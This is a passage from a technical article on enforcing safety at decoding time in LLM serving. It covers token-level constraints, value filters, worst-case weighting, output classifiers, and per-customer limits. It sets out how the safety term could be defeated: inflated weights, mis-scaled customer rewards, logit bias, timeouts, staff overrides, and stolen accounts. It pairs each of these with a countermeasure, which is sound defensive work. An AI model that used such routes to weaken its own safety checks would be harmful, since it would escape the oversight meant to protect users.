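*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies the limit at every token instead. Its method, SITAlign, maximises helpfulness while keeping the expected harmlessness of the finished reply above a threshold, and it recalculates the penalty as the text grows. A dangerous prompt can therefore get a larger penalty than a request for a recipe. To choose a threshold, the researchers had GPT-4 judge replies from different ranges of the reward model's scores, which ran from −36 to 0. It judged more than 90% of those scoring −12 or higher to be harmless.

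At that threshold, SITAlign improved on multi-objective decoding's helpfulness by 22.3% in GPT-4's comparisons while meeting the harmlessness requirement. But the requirement again applies to an average, here over the possible next tokens, so the system can still pick a token that falls below the threshold. SITAlign is also slow, because it writes out continuations to score each candidate token.

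### Filtering out unsafe tokens

In all the designs so far except the threshold rules, a high enough score on another objective can make up for a low safety score. A filter prevents this. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that lets the base model generate text normally and intervenes only when a token looks likely to lead to an unsafe reply.

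At each step, the base model proposes a token. A small neural network reads the model's internal state and estimates the probability that the finished reply will be safe. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the server accepts the token. Otherwise, it samples up to 39 more and accepts the first one that passes. If none does, it accepts the one with the highest estimate.

Suppose the network estimates the probability of a safe ending at 10% after complying, 60% after hedging and 95% after refusing, and the threshold is 50%. The base model's probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become 0, 0.67 and 0.33. Hedging is still twice as likely as refusing because the filter scales the probabilities of all acceptable tokens by the same factor.

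A provider could run such a filter after adding a customer's reward, so that no finite reward could bring back an excluded token. However, the network was trained to predict how the base model would finish a reply, so its estimates may be wrong when a customer's reward has steered the text away from what the base model would write.

The provider sets the threshold by choosing α, the largest share of safe replies that the filter may disturb. It collects safe replies from the base model and records the lowest estimate each one reached. It then picks the highest threshold that disturbs few enough of them. With 100 safe replies and an α of 0.05, at most four may fall below the threshold.

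This guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate, provided that real prompts resemble the calibration prompts. But it only protects harmless replies from interference and doesn't limit the number of harmful ones. A poor network leads to a lower threshold and less safety.

The table shows the results for one set of prompts, HH-RLHF, on which the base model's replies were harmless 84% of the time.

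| α | Harmless | Helpful | Unchanged replies | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83% | 68.9 |
| 0.25 | 89.5% | 47.5% | 64% | 65.4 |
| 0.45 | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44% | 61.7 |
| 0.65 | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31% | 57.4 |
| 0.85 | 96.0% | 42.0% | 13% | 44.7 |

With the gentlest setting, safety doesn't improve. Raising it to 93.5% requires a setting that may disturb up to 45% of safe replies, and the filter then changes more than half of all replies. But a changed reply isn't necessarily a refusal, and the other decoding methods in the comparison changed every reply.

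The fall in helpfulness is partly intended, because the judge rated answers to harmful requests as helpful and refusals as unhelpful. Among safe replies, Einbinder and colleagues found no significant loss of helpfulness from their method but some loss from the others.

The filter can also make replies less safe. In three of the published examples, the base model's reply was safe and the filtered one was not. At an α of 0.85, the server ran out of acceptable tokens at some point in 68% of replies and had to use one below the threshold. A provider that needs to enforce the threshold strictly could end the reply there instead. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both labelled the network's training data and judged the results, so the harmlessness figures may somewhat overstate how safe the replies are. The model agreed with the researchers on 91.4% of a sample of 280.

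### Weights for the worst case

Users can't set the safety weight in Son and colleagues' worst-case method, because the server computes all the weights. In their tests, the base model proposed 16 candidate blocks at a time, each 16 tokens long, and separate networks predicted how a reply continuing from each block would score on every objective. The server started with equal weights, used these predictions to shift weight towards the objective predicted to score worst, and then chose a block.

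On five objectives from the UltraFeedback dataset, equal weighting sacrificed safety to improve the others, and the worst-case method avoided this. GPT-4o also compared replies with the base model's, using the lower of each reply's helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The worst-case method beat the base model 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.6% for equal weighting. It took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, slightly more than the 3.14 for equal weighting but ten times as long as the base model alone.

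This method protects whichever objective is doing worst, which isn't always safety. If the base model refuses too much, the weight moves to helpfulness. The result also depends on where each reward's scale starts, which is arbitrary for rewards learned from comparisons. If a customer attached a reward whose scores were all around −100, that objective would always look worst and would take nearly all the weight from safety. The provider would have to supply every objective itself, or fix the scales and add a minimum safety weight.

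### Checking the finished reply

The server can also run a separate classifier on each finished reply and withhold those it rates as too harmful, as some commercial APIs already do. No reply that scores above the classifier's threshold then reaches the user, whatever weights and rewards were used in the mix.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 replies are harmful, and that the classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It withholds 90 harmful replies and 99 harmless ones, so more than half of the blocked replies are harmless even though the classifier is fairly accurate. A safety term in the mix leaves fewer harmful replies to catch, so the provider can use a more lenient threshold and block fewer harmless ones.

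The two safeguards should use different models, because a reply that the safety reward model wrongly scored as safe during generation will probably pass the final check if the same model runs it. When the check blocks a reply, the server could generate a second one with a higher safety weight, which roughly doubles the compute for those requests. The server also has to hold back the text until the check finishes, so users can't watch the reply appear word by word.

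### What else the server must control

Even a well-designed mixing step can fail because of the software around it.

| Part of the system | How the safety term could lose its force | A rule that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight vector | A customer raises every other weight | Cap all the weights and reject negative ones |
| Missing settings | The server reads an absent safety weight as zero | Use the provider's default |
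| Returned numbers | The server records log-probabilities before adding the safety term | Return only the mixed distribution |
| Customers' rewards and models | Their scores outweigh the safety score | Clip or rescale them, then calibrate again |
| Logit bias and custom code | They overwhelm or replace the mixed scores | Limit their size and run a safety filter last |
| Breakdowns | The safety model times out and the server carries on without it | Return an error |

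The drawback of the last rule is that the whole service stops whenever the safety model does. A provider may be tempted to make an exception to keep its service running, so it needs a spare copy of the safety model.

Staff can get around all of these rules. Engineers need to change the safety weight for testing, and a lowered weight may stay in place after the test ends. The provider can log every change, require a second person to approve it, and restore the old value automatically after a set time. It can also send the server a fixed set of prompts every few minutes and compare the mixed distributions with stored copies. Unlike an outside auditor, the provider has the full distribution, so it could spot even a small cut in the safety weight from a single request.

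Application developers need limits too. If a developer may choose a safety weight within the permitted range, the server should attach that choice to the developer's account so that end users can't change it.

### Different limits for verified users

A safety term that nobody can remove will sometimes get in the way of legitimate work. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) make this case against giving every user the same safety rules in *Controllable Safety Alignment*. Video game writers need violent language, and people who run harassment training need to recognise discriminatory remarks. Norms also differ between countries, so a publisher in a region that prohibits alcohol may want stricter rules than the provider's. Retraining a model for each group would cost too much.

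They propose letting providers vary the rules for authorised users, though they don't describe a running service. A safety expert at the game company would write a description of what the model may and may not produce. The provider would review it, change it if necessary, and give the company its own address for requests. The company's staff and customers would use that address, but they couldn't edit the description or reach the adjustable model directly.

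A provider that mixes rewards could do the same by setting the minimum safety weight at, say, 1 for the public and 0.5 for a studio whose application it has approved. But if there is only one safety weight, halving it to allow sword fights would also loosen the rules on real weapons. The provider would need separate safety terms for fictional violence, weapons, self-harm and so on, each with its own minimum.

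Written rules can be more precise. One description from Zhang and colleagues allows blood and dead bodies in a game but not severed limbs. They object to decoding-time methods because every new objective needs a new reward model, and nobody is likely to train one for severed limbs. But written rules work only if the model follows them reliably. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini such descriptions with worked examples, its score for being helpful while following the rules fell from 0.281 to 0.222, so they trained models specifically for the task. A provider could use written rules for fine distinctions and keep a minimum weight or a filter for the few harms it never wants to allow.

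Verification answers the objection well for a studio with a legal department. It helps a novelist working alone or a small charity that gives drug advice less, because they may have as good a reason but no one to handle the application. Some people also won't want to tell a provider what they are working on. And an approved account can be stolen or shared, so the provider would have to keep monitoring it. These problems are reasons to set the public minimum no higher than necessary and save the review for requests that carry serious risks.
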